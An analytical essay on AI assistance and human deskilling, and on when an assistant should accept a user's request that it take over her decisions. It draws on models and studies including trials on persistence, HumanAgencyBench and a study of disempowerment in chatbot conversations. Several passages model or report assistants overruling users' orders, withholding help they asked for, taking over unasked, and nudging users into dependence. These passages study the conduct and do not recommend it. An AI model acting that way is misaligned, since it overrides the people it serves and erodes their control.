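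One remedy in the paper is to add a penalty for each delegated task when deciding how much to delegate. A penalty of 0.09 makes delegating to an AI of skill 0.6 no more attractive than delegating to one of skill 0.5, which is enough to keep a person who starts by delegating 20 percent from losing her skill. Studying the AI's work also helps. If studying pulls her skill toward the AI's as strongly as forgetting pulls it toward zero, she ends with half the AI's skill instead of none. Huang and Vishnoi find the same two outcomes in several variants of the model, mostly by simulation. They describe the model as a guide to qualitative patterns and have not fitted it to data from real people.

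### When help replaces effort

An AI can also reduce practice without taking over a whole task, because the person makes less effort. In the model from Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, output depends on the total input

x = e + h(s, a)

where e is effort, s is skill, a is the level of AI assistance, and h is a function that rises with both skill and assistance. Each extra unit of input adds no more output than the one before. People work until more effort is no longer worth its cost, which happens at some input x*. Their effort is therefore x* − h(s, a), or zero if skill and assistance already provide enough. A person moves up one skill level at a rate that increases with effort, and slips down one level at a constant rate.

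Suppose a person is either a novice (skill s = 0) or an expert (s = 3), and input is the sum of effort, skill and assistance. The first unit of input produces 2 units of output, and each further unit produces 0.5. Each unit of effort lowers the person's payoff by 1, so people stop working once their input reaches 1. Novices become experts at a rate of 0.1 plus their effort, and experts become novices again at a rate of 1. The long-run averages are as follows.

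| AI assistance | Novice's effort | Share of time as an expert | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52% | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 38% | 2.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 2.14 |
| 2 | 0 | 9% | 2.64 |

More assistance never lowers output at either skill level. Average output still falls as assistance rises from 0 to 1, because fewer people become experts. It recovers when assistance reaches 2, because novices have no effort left to cut and the extra assistance only adds to output. Aouad and colleagues compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

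Their main theorem gives a condition for such a decline. It applies just below the level of assistance at which people of a given skill stop making any effort. In that range, more assistance lowers average output if it reduces the odds of reaching the next skill level by a larger percentage than it increases the extra output people would have at that level. In the example, raising assistance from 0.99 to 1 cuts those odds by 9 percent and increases an expert's extra output by only 0.3 percent.

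The theorem also requires skill to fade fast enough. If skill barely fades, nearly everyone reaches the top level and the paradox disappears. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the paradox for advanced or newly learned skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library, and not for basic ones. The main analysis assumes that people consider only the present when they choose their effort, but the researchers report that the paradox can still occur when people plan ahead.

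They find a second paradox when the AI sometimes fails. Making it more helpful when it works can lower average output, because people decide how much effort to put in before they know whether it will fail, and they have done less of the work themselves when it does.

### When people copy each other

People also decide whether to use AI by looking at how others are doing. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, study a population in which everyone either works alone or uses AI:

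payoff of working alone = bₕ × skill

payoff of using AI = bₐ − c·x

Here x is the share of people who use AI, and c measures how much AI-assisted work loses value as more of it looks alike. The skill of people who work alone moves towards 1, and the skill of AI users moves towards a minimum η at the same rate. People tend to copy others with higher payoffs, and they also switch at random at a rate m.

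As more people use AI, average skill falls, so working alone pays less and more people switch to AI. The growing similarity of AI-assisted work pushes the other way. For some range of AI benefits bₐ, the population has two stable states, one with low adoption and high skill and the other with high adoption and low skill, if and only if

bₕ(1 − η) − c > 8m

In the paper's example, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.016. As the benefit of AI slowly increases, adoption stays low until the benefit reaches about 0.925, then jumps to a high level. If the benefit then declines, people don't go back to working alone until it falls to about 0.325, so making the AI slightly less attractive after the jump would not bring their skills back.

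This condition assumes that people who work alone have only average skill, which is reasonable if people change their minds much faster than their skills change. If people stick with their choices, those who work alone remain more skilled. That makes high adoption easier to reverse, but it can split the population into skilled people and dependent ones. Frigerio and colleagues also find that more varied AI output can make high adoption harder to reverse, because it removes one of the reasons to stop using AI.

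### Assistants that leave room for mistakes

An assistant can also help in ways that preserve practice. Bragg and Brunskill proposed an early method in 2019, which Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, describe and use as a comparison. It computes

gap = value of the expert's action − value of the student's action

and overrides the student only if the gap exceeds a threshold, with a probability that increases with the gap. The student can therefore learn from small mistakes, while the assistant prevents many of the costly ones. With a threshold of 4, a savings assistant would let the saver buy the safe fund when the risky one was better for her by 3, but might step in if she bought the risky fund when the safe one was better by 5. To do this, it has to know the value of each choice to her.

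Srivastava and colleagues instead look for the situations in which a student has most to learn. They estimate how learnable a situation is by

learnability = average reward from there with help − average reward from there without help

Learnability is low where a person can already manage alone and where she would fail even with help. Proximal State Nudging considers several possible routes and picks the one with the best combination of learnability and task reward. It also reduces its help in proportion to learnability, so it steers her towards a useful challenge and then leaves more of it to her.

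Sixty people, mostly university students, took part in a driving-simulator test of the new method. Half raced around a track and half practised parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with the new method, ten with an assistant that simply blended their steering with an expert's, and ten alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

In the racing task, lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with simple blending. People who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more still, but they had more than twice as many collisions while practising and gained less in smoothness and in similarity to an expert's driving. In the parking task, the new method's advantage was clearest when people started from an angle they had not practised, where they improved more than seven times as much as with blending.

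These ratios can look large if the comparison group barely improved, and each group had only ten people. The results suggest that an assistant can make practice safer without removing most of the learning. They do not show that it prevents experienced people from losing skill, because everyone took the final test in the same session as the practice and had no time to forget.

### A coach with its own reward

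Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, give the assistant a different reward from the person's. In their Coaching Game, the learner wants to do well now and is happy to accept help. The coach's reward is the discounted total reward the learner could expect to earn if the coach permanently stopped helping at that moment.

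The coach can't observe the learner's skill directly, so it infers her skill from her performance. To train the coach, Wang and colleagues simulated learners whose skill could rise after a success or a failure. Beginners gained most from successes, and better learners gained more from failures. The coach earned a reward whenever the learner's skill rose. The researchers prove that if one coach makes improvement at least as likely at every skill level as another coach does, it earns at least as much of the original reward. But the proof assumes that skill never falls, so it doesn't cover the kind of decline that concerns the saver.

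Thirty-three people, mostly beginners, then learned to steer a simulated racing drone through 12 gates. Each practiced for about 40 minutes with one of three coaches. Among those with the new coach, unassisted lap times fell by 27.9 percent on average, and people failed 3.5 fewer times per lap. Lap times fell by 11.3 percent with a coach that withdrew help on a fixed schedule and by 6.2 percent with one that stepped in only as much as necessary.

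The improvement with the new coach was clearly statistically significant, but the coach's advantage over the others was not (p-values between 0.09 and 0.16). The study also had no group that practised without a coach, which matters because people in the racing study improved their lap times most by practising alone.

Wang and colleagues argue that coaching needs separate rewards because the coach has to accept worse results now so that the person can be independent later. In the two-year savings calculation, though, the person and the assistant share a single reward, and the assistant still lets her practise if the assistant is likely enough to disappear. A separate reward is necessary when the person is too short-sighted to value her future skill, or when the designer wants her to have that skill whether or not she will need it. The coach's reward is calculated as if the coach always leaves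 immediately, so in the savings example a coach with this reward would have her practise even if the coach were certain to stay.

### What the trials measured

The calculation assumes that practice builds skill and disuse erodes it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised trials with a total of 1,222 people. Some had a chatbot that gave correct answers on request, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

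| Trial | Solved, after AI help | Solved, without earlier AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second trial. The first trial probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants could pass that test by copying the chatbot's answers. The second trial tested people before the chatbot appeared, and the gap in solved problems was 6 points, down from 17 in the first trial.

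How people used the chatbot also seems to matter. In the second trial, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them. The groups performed similarly on the first test, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

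These trials are good evidence that getting answers from AI can leave people less able or less willing to work alone a few minutes later. They are little evidence about losing 5 percent of a skill each month, because the sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. The people without AI had also just had more practice, so part of the gap may be skill that the AI users failed to gain. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or build up with daily use.

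Other evidence for lasting decay is less direct. Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that unused cognitive skills halve within weeks or months, faster than the roughly 13 months in the savings example. An observational study found that experienced doctors detected fewer precancerous growths in unaided colonoscopies after months of working with AI. This is closer to the saver's situation, but the study had no random assignment, so other changes could explain the decline. Neither source gives a rate of decay for choosing a fund once a month.

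### Telling people what they are handing over

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the harm could be reduced without limiting what the AI would do. In the experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without help. One group practised without AI, and everyone else had an assistant that gave general guidance by default and complete answers when asked.

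Between problems, some participants received feedback on how much help they had requested so far and what this meant for their skills, with a prompt to reflect on whether they understood the method. Others earned more points when they used less help. A correct answer earned 10 points with at most general guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. A third group received both the feedback and the points, and a fourth received neither.

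The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for complete answers (odds ratio 0.47). If half of the requests would otherwise have been for complete answers, that share would fall to 32 percent. The feedback also raised the odds of success on the unaided test by about half (odds ratio 1.51), which would, for example, raise the share of problems solved from 50 to 60 percent. The researchers found no evidence that the points changed either outcome.

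A savings assistant could similarly tell the saver that it has chosen the fund in eleven of the last twelve months and ask whether she could explain its latest choice. She could still let the assistant make the next decision. But the test came soon after practice, as in the trials by Liu and colleagues, so it is unclear whether such reminders would preserve a skill over years.

### If she does not want the skill

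The saver may not want to become good at choosing funds. Maier and colleagues point out that handing over mental work can free people for what matters more to them and is not harmful in itself. Whether it does harm depends on which skills they are trying to build.

The two-year calculation can include how much she dislikes or enjoys deciding for herself. Suppose each month of deciding is as much trouble to her as losing 0.05 of a right choice. Practice is then better only if the risk that the assistant vanishes is above 58 percent, rather than 35 percent. If each month is at least as much trouble as losing 0.2 of a right choice, a takeover is better even if the assistant is certain to vanish after a year. If she enjoys deciding, the threshold falls below 35 percent.

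She could also protect herself without practising. The assistant could leave her a simple written rule that picks the right fund 80 percent of the time. If the assistant vanished after a year, she would still make 20.4 right choices over the two years, slightly more than the 20.3 from practising throughout. Letting the assistant take over is then at least as good as practising, whatever the risk of losing it. Such a fallback may suit someone who cares about the result and not the skill.

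It does not replace everything that skill provides. The calculation assumes that the assistant stays right 90 percent of the time. If its choices got worse, she would have to notice before she could dismiss it or turn to the written rule, and after two idle years she might be unable to tell. To be able to end the delegation in practice, she needs at least enough knowledge to recognise poor results and to know how to leave. This takes much less knowledge than choosing well every month, and an occasional review might be enough to maintain it.

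An assistant with the coach's reward from Wang and colleagues would ignore a person's wishes, because that reward counts only how well she could manage alone. It might withhold help that she had asked for and would never regret receiving. Liu and colleagues want AI systems to withhold help in some cases, and doubt that measures aimed at users will help more than slightly. Their case is strongest for children learning fractions, who need fractions for later mathematics and can't yet judge what they will want. It is weaker for an adult who understands what she is giving up and would prefer to spend the time on something else.

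Her wish may itself be a result of delegating. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people get used to instant answers, working alone feels like more effort. The effort of deciding might equal 0.05 of a right choice in trouble when the takeover began and 0.2 a year later. At a risk of 60 percent, the calculation would favour practice with the first figure and a takeover with the second. The assistant should therefore ask her at the start, before delegating can change her answer, whether she wants to be able to make these decisions herself in two years. It can remind her of the answer if she later says she has lost interest.

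## What do the models say about a request to take over?

When the saver tells the assistant "From now on, you decide", she changes who will pick her funds. A modeller can represent this by adding a variable, c, to the state to record who places the next order. "Buy the risky fund" changes the saver's balances but leaves c unchanged, while "you decide" sets c to the assistant. The handover is revocable if she always has some action, such as typing "stop", that sets c back to her, and irrevocable if she has none.

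A request to take over has a wider scope than an instruction about one task, and the scope is often vague, since "you decide" could cover the choice of fund, the amount, or the opening of new accounts. The request also lasts, so the assistant repeats any mistake. If her θ is 2 and the assistant takes it to be 1, a single order leaves her 5 points worse off on average (−4 instead of 1), and a year of monthly orders leaves her 60 points worse off. The assistant also gets less evidence. After an ordinary instruction, it learns something new about her from next month's order, but after a handover she places no more orders, and it can observe only whether she complains or takes the decision back. If the handover is irrevocable, even a complaint changes nothing unless the assistant chooses to listen.

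Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, define delegation formally. Their model has a user and an assistant who take turns changing the state of a task. Delegation exists if there is some change, from s to s′, that either of them could bring about:

P(s′ | s, aᴾ) > 0 and P(s′ | s, aᴬ) > 0

The amount of delegation is the share of such changes that the assistant actually makes:

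D = changes made by the assistant / changes made by either

By this definition, the savings app allowed delegation even before she asked the assistant to take over, because both she and the assistant could place orders. Her request moves D from 0 to 1. If she still placed three of the year's twelve orders herself, D would be 0.75. The formula doesn't include how long the arrangement lasts or whether she can end it, so D is 1 whenever the assistant places all twelve orders.

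The definition separates revocable from irrevocable handovers, a distinction Gori and colleagues do not discuss. Once a takeover is irrevocable, the user can no longer place an order, so the first condition fails and the arrangement is no longer delegation. It instead fits their definition of modulation, in which the user's actions affect the task only through the assistant. Their example is the software that turns mouse movements into cursor movements. That software responds to the user's hand, though, while an assistant that has permanently taken over need not respond to her.

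### How much does the request prove?

An assistant that infers what she wants treats her request as evidence. Suppose a handover for one year either suits her, and leaves her 4 points better off than deciding herself, or does not, and leaves her 10 points worse off. Before she speaks, the assistant considers the two equally likely. It thinks she would make the request with probability 0.8 if the handover suits her and 0.3 if it does not. Bayes' rule then gives

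P(suits her | she asks) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

value of accepting = 0.73 × 4 − 0.27 × 10 ≈ 0.2

Accepting would have been worth −3 without the request, so her request makes a large difference, but accepting is still only just worthwhile. A bad handover loses two and a half times what a good one gains, so she has to be more than two and a half times as likely to ask when a handover suits her as when it does not. If she would ask half the time even when it does not suit her, her request implies only a 62 percent chance that it does, and accepting is worth −1.4.

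The result therefore depends on how often people ask for this and turn out to be badly served, which is very hard to measure. A woman who has had a tiring week may well ask whether or not a handover suits her. The assistant can also raise this rate. If it has made placing an order tedious, or has praised its own record every month, she becomes likely to ask either way. If she were certain to ask in both cases, her request would give the assistant no information, and accepting would again be worth −3.

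Waiting helps show whether the request suits her. If she makes the same request a month later, for independent reasons, the chance that it suits her rises to 88 percent and the value of accepting rises to 2.3. Even with the less favourable figure of 0.5, a second request brings the value just above zero. A second request in the same bad week would add little evidence.

Asking her a question could help more. If she could say truthfully whether the arrangement suits her, the assistant would accept only in the good case, and the average would be 2.9. But if the assistant asks "are you sure?" while she is in the same mood, she will mostly give the same answer. The assistant is more likely to learn something new by asking about a particular case, such as whether she would have wanted to step in during last spring's crash.

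### What the right to end it is worth

So far, she has lost the full 10 points from a bad handover. Suppose she can end the handover, and loses only 2 points if she notices the problem and does so. The calculation then depends on how likely she is to notice.

| Chance she ends a bad handover | Average loss if it is bad | Value if she would wrongly ask 30% of the time | Value if she would wrongly ask 50% of the time | Chance of suiting her needed to accept |
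|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.2 | −1.4 | 71% |
| 50% | 6 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 100% | 2 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 33% |

People probably ask more casually for something they can undo, so a request for a revocable handover may be weaker evidence. The right to end the handover can make up for that in this example. Suppose she would wrongly ask for an irrevocable handover 30 percent of the time and a revocable one 50 percent of the time. The revocable handover is still better as long as she would end a bad one slightly more than half the time.

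The table assumes that she never ends a good handover by mistake. If she would end one in a panic, she loses part of the 4 points, which is why someone might ask in advance to be overridden.

Her right to end the handover also gives the assistant some evidence about whether it suits her. If she would end a bad handover with probability 0.2 in any month, six months without her ending it raise the probability that it suits her from 73 to 91 percent. This inference holds only if she is still checking her account. If she stopped months ago and the assistant assumes she still checks, it will grow steadily more confident without any new evidence.

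Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A saver who has the right to end the handover, but has forgotten the password and could not tell a good year from a bad one, keeps her formal authority but has lost most of her real authority. She therefore belongs in the top row of the table, whatever the terms of her contract.

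Some economists think an irrevocable handover of authority cannot happen in companies. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority In Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. That power is less reassuring for the saver. She may be able to overturn the assistant's next order, but not one that has already put her money into a product she can't leave for ten years.

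Awkwardly, the calculation favours taking over unasked if she would always notice a bad handover. The assistant then needs only a 33 percent chance that the handover suits her, and it put that chance at 50 percent before she said anything, so taking over would be worth 1 point on average. The easier a handover is to undo, the less an assistant that maximises inferred reward needs her to ask for it.

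### Handing over or asking for advice

She could also keep the decision and ask the assistant what it would do. Economists have compared these two arrangements for an agent who knows more than his principal but wants something slightly different. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the principal does better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice if the agent's bias is small relative to her uncertainty. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, studied a case close to the saver's, with an informed financial adviser and an investor who may or may not recognize his bias.

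The standard version of the model shows why. Suppose the right share of her savings to put in the risky fund is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. A human adviser knows the right share, but he earns commission and would like her to invest 10 percentage points more. If she believed whatever figure he named, he would always name one 10 points too high. She knows this, so she can't rely on an exact figure from him, only on vague advice.

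With a bias of 10 points, he can credibly say "low" when the right share is below 30 percent and "high" when it is above. She then invests 15 percent or 65 percent, the middle of each range. When the right share is exactly 30 percent, he would like 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he gains nothing by lying. But the share she invests is often far from the right one. If she let him decide, the share would always be off by 10 points.

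The next table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points. In the last column, the adviser decides but cannot go above a cap, which is 100 percent minus his bias in each case.

| Adviser's bias | She asks for advice | She hands over | She hands over with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 points | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| 20 points | 24.7 | 20.0 | 17.1 |
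| 30 points | 28.9 | 30.0 | 23.2 |

At 30 points no advice is credible, so she invests 50 percent and does slightly better than if she had handed over the decision. Handing over becomes the best choice again if a cap limits its scope. Scope is one of the things that the request "you decide" leaves unspecified.

Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, list conditions under which asking for advice can still be better than delegating. The principal may be unsure how biased the agent is, the agent may not be fully informed, or the principal may know something the agent does not. The last two conditions hold for the saver, who knows her own θ.

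They also tested this choice in a laboratory. A manager had to pick one of three projects, and only the worker knew which was best. The two wanted the same project in three of the four possible situations and opposite projects in the fourth. The manager could decide after hearing from the worker, or let the worker decide, with or without ruling out some projects. As the theory predicted, managers who delegated set tighter limits when a conflict was more likely. But workers' messages were more informative than the simplest version of the theory allows, and neither a dislike of lying nor gullible managers seemed to explain this. The behaviour roughly fitted a more complicated equilibrium, in which people randomise and the manager does better by listening and then deciding than by delegating, even with the best restrictions. This is a reason to be cautious about applying Dessein's result to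 real people.

A more basic reason not to apply the result to every assistant is that it depends on the agent distorting his advice to get his way. An assistant with a wrong model of her may be just as biased, but if it honestly reports the share it believes is right, and she knows its reports tend to be 10 points too high, she can subtract 10. Her corrected figure then has no error, while handing over the decision leaves an error of 10 points. If she does not know about the bias, she will follow the advice and end up where a handover would have put her. So in this model, her only reason to prefer handing the decision to an honest assistant is the trouble it saves her.

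Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This differs from the off-switch theorem because that theorem assumes the person knows what the action is worth to her. Dessein's principal knows less than the agent, so she has to guess the action's worth from his proposal, and he will choose proposals she won't veto. A veto over each order therefore helps little if a saver can't judge orders. A right to end the whole arrangement may help more, because she can use it after seeing a year of results.

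Delegating a decision can also change what the agent chooses to learn. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who has been given the decision learns which action is best for himself and takes it. If the principal keeps the decision, she discounts advice based on such information, which in some cases leads the expert to learn things that are equally useful to both. Similarly, an assistant that still has to convince the saver each month may have more reason to learn about her plans.

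### Four rules, three requests

This table applies the four rules for the assistant to three versions of what she might say. The table marks a verdict as a theorem if it can be proved from the model's assumptions, as a definition if it only restates the rule, and as a reading if it depends on a choice the modeller still has to make.

| Rule | "Buy the risky fund today" | "You decide, until I say stop" | "You decide, and ignore me if I change my mind" |
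|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Buys it (definition) | Takes over, and stops when told (definition) | Takes over; has two conflicting orders once she says stop (reading) |
| Inferred reward | May buy it at first; in time overrules some orders if she errs (theorem) | Accepts if the handover is likely enough to suit her (reading) | Prefers the version she can end, if she never misjudges when to end it (theorem); otherwise it depends on the odds (reading) |
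| Empowerment | Buys it, so that her orders have effects (reading) | Accepts if this adds to what she can bring about (reading) | Refuses if it can (theorem) |
| Agency floor | Buys it (reading) | Accepts if the floor counts what she could do, even if she never does it (reading) | Refuses, whatever the gain (definition) |

Milli and colleagues' theorem applies to single orders and requires a model of her that includes the true θ. The off-switch theorem applies to the version of the handover she can end, with "let the handover continue" as the proposed action. It also assumes that she loses nothing by ending the handover. If she makes mistakes, the assistant could favour the irrevocable version even if she had asked for the one she can end.

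The theorem for empowerment holds because an irrevocable takeover leaves her with 0 bits. Empowerment is measured as mutual information, which is never negative, so any arrangement that leaves her some influence scores higher. The theorem applies only within the time horizon the modeller has chosen. The conclusion that the floor rules out a takeover also assumes that the floor is above zero, that it applies every month and that she can't waive it.

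Most conclusions about a revocable handover are interpretations of the models, even though this is the request people are most likely to make. Under the original measure of empowerment, the assistant may accept. Under effective empowerment, it would try to hand some orders back. A floor is similarly ambiguous, because it could count the orders she is able to place or only those she actually places. If it counts only those she places, the handover breaks the floor even if she could end it tomorrow.

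An obedient assistant has trouble only with the last request, where the person has given it two conflicting instructions. If the rule is to follow the latest order, the person can revoke any handover. But she can't revoke one that was meant to bind if the rule is to follow the order that was meant to bind. Both rules count as obedience, so requiring the assistant to obey doesn't determine which rule it should use.

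### What people hand over in practice

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often people cede decisions to an assistant and whether they like the result. They looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

In one study, a person is disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly hers, or her actions do not fit her values. You can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model filtered out conversations where disempowerment is hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 percent of the stronger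 model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

The category closest to a takeover request is action distortion potential, in which users hand over decisions or actions that involve their values. A case is moderate if the user regularly hands over significant decisions, and severe if they do so across many parts of life. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 113 was moderate and 1 in 6,000 severe. Severe potential was more common for distorted beliefs (1 in 1,300) and distorted value judgements (1 in 2,100).

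The rates varied a great deal by subject. Across the three categories, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential (closer to 9.5 percent in the chart in Anthropic's summary). The chart shows only about 1.2 percent for business and finance. This may be partly because the ratings concern values, and choosing between two funds is less personal than ending a relationship. An ordinary request like the saver's might not be flagged at all. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone else is not in itself disempowering.

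In the cases that were detected, people mostly asked for what the assistant gave them. They typed requests like "what should I do" and "write this for me", accepted complete scripts for messages to partners and relatives, and came back for the next step. Anthropic describes this as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliges instead of redirecting them.

Users had rated a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs up or down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations with signs that people had acted against their values, such as regret over a message that Claude had drafted, got a lower share than average. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

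The ratings are voluntary and each covers a whole conversation, so they can't show how someone would have rated a different answer. They still bear on the Bayesian example, because they suggest that approval at the time is a poor guide to whether a handover suits her, since people also approve of exchanges they may later regret. The study can't supply the missing figure of 0.3, because it doesn't observe who was well served. Signs of actions that people regretted appeared in 0.018 percent of the December conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, and someone who regrets a decision a month later seldom returns to the same conversation to mention it.

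Training on people's preferences may not correct the problem either. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores answers roughly as people would. They used 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt an assistant to take over someone's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. The program that classified the answers was noisy, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

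### Do assistants give the decision back?

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assistants themselves in *HumanAgencyBench*. One of their six tests, Defer Important Decisions, consists of 500 messages written by a language model. In each, a simulated user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says she will act on the answer. In early trials the assistants consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers added reasons for the assistant to decide, such as the user's stress.

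Another language model, OpenAI's o3, marked each answer out of 10 by subtracting points for listed faults. The 25 assistants averaged 39.2 percent of the available points.

| Developer | Average score for leaving important decisions to the user |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

The typical answer expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. Models from the same company could differ as much as models from different companies. OpenAI's ranged from 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1-Mini to 48.8 percent for o3. o3, OpenAI's best scorer, also marked the answers, which could have biased the scores, but the rankings hardly changed when the researchers repeated the marking of 20 assistants with three other models. o3's marks on this test agreed closely with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all six tests,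 o3's marks agreed only moderately with people's, although they were closer to the average human rating than individual raters' marks were to each other.

The newest assistants in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the scores do not describe current products. The scores are better evidence that greater ability does not automatically make an assistant leave decisions to the user. The researchers warn against using the benchmark to rank assistants or treating it as a score to maximise.

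The test also assumes that an assistant should not make a consequential decision for someone after a single message. That is sensible when the assistant knows nothing about her, but would be odd if it had managed her savings for two years. An assistant that inferred her reward correctly might lose points for a decision that served her well. Each test ends with one reply about one decision. No simulated user asks the assistant to make such decisions from then on, or returns months later to take the decision back.
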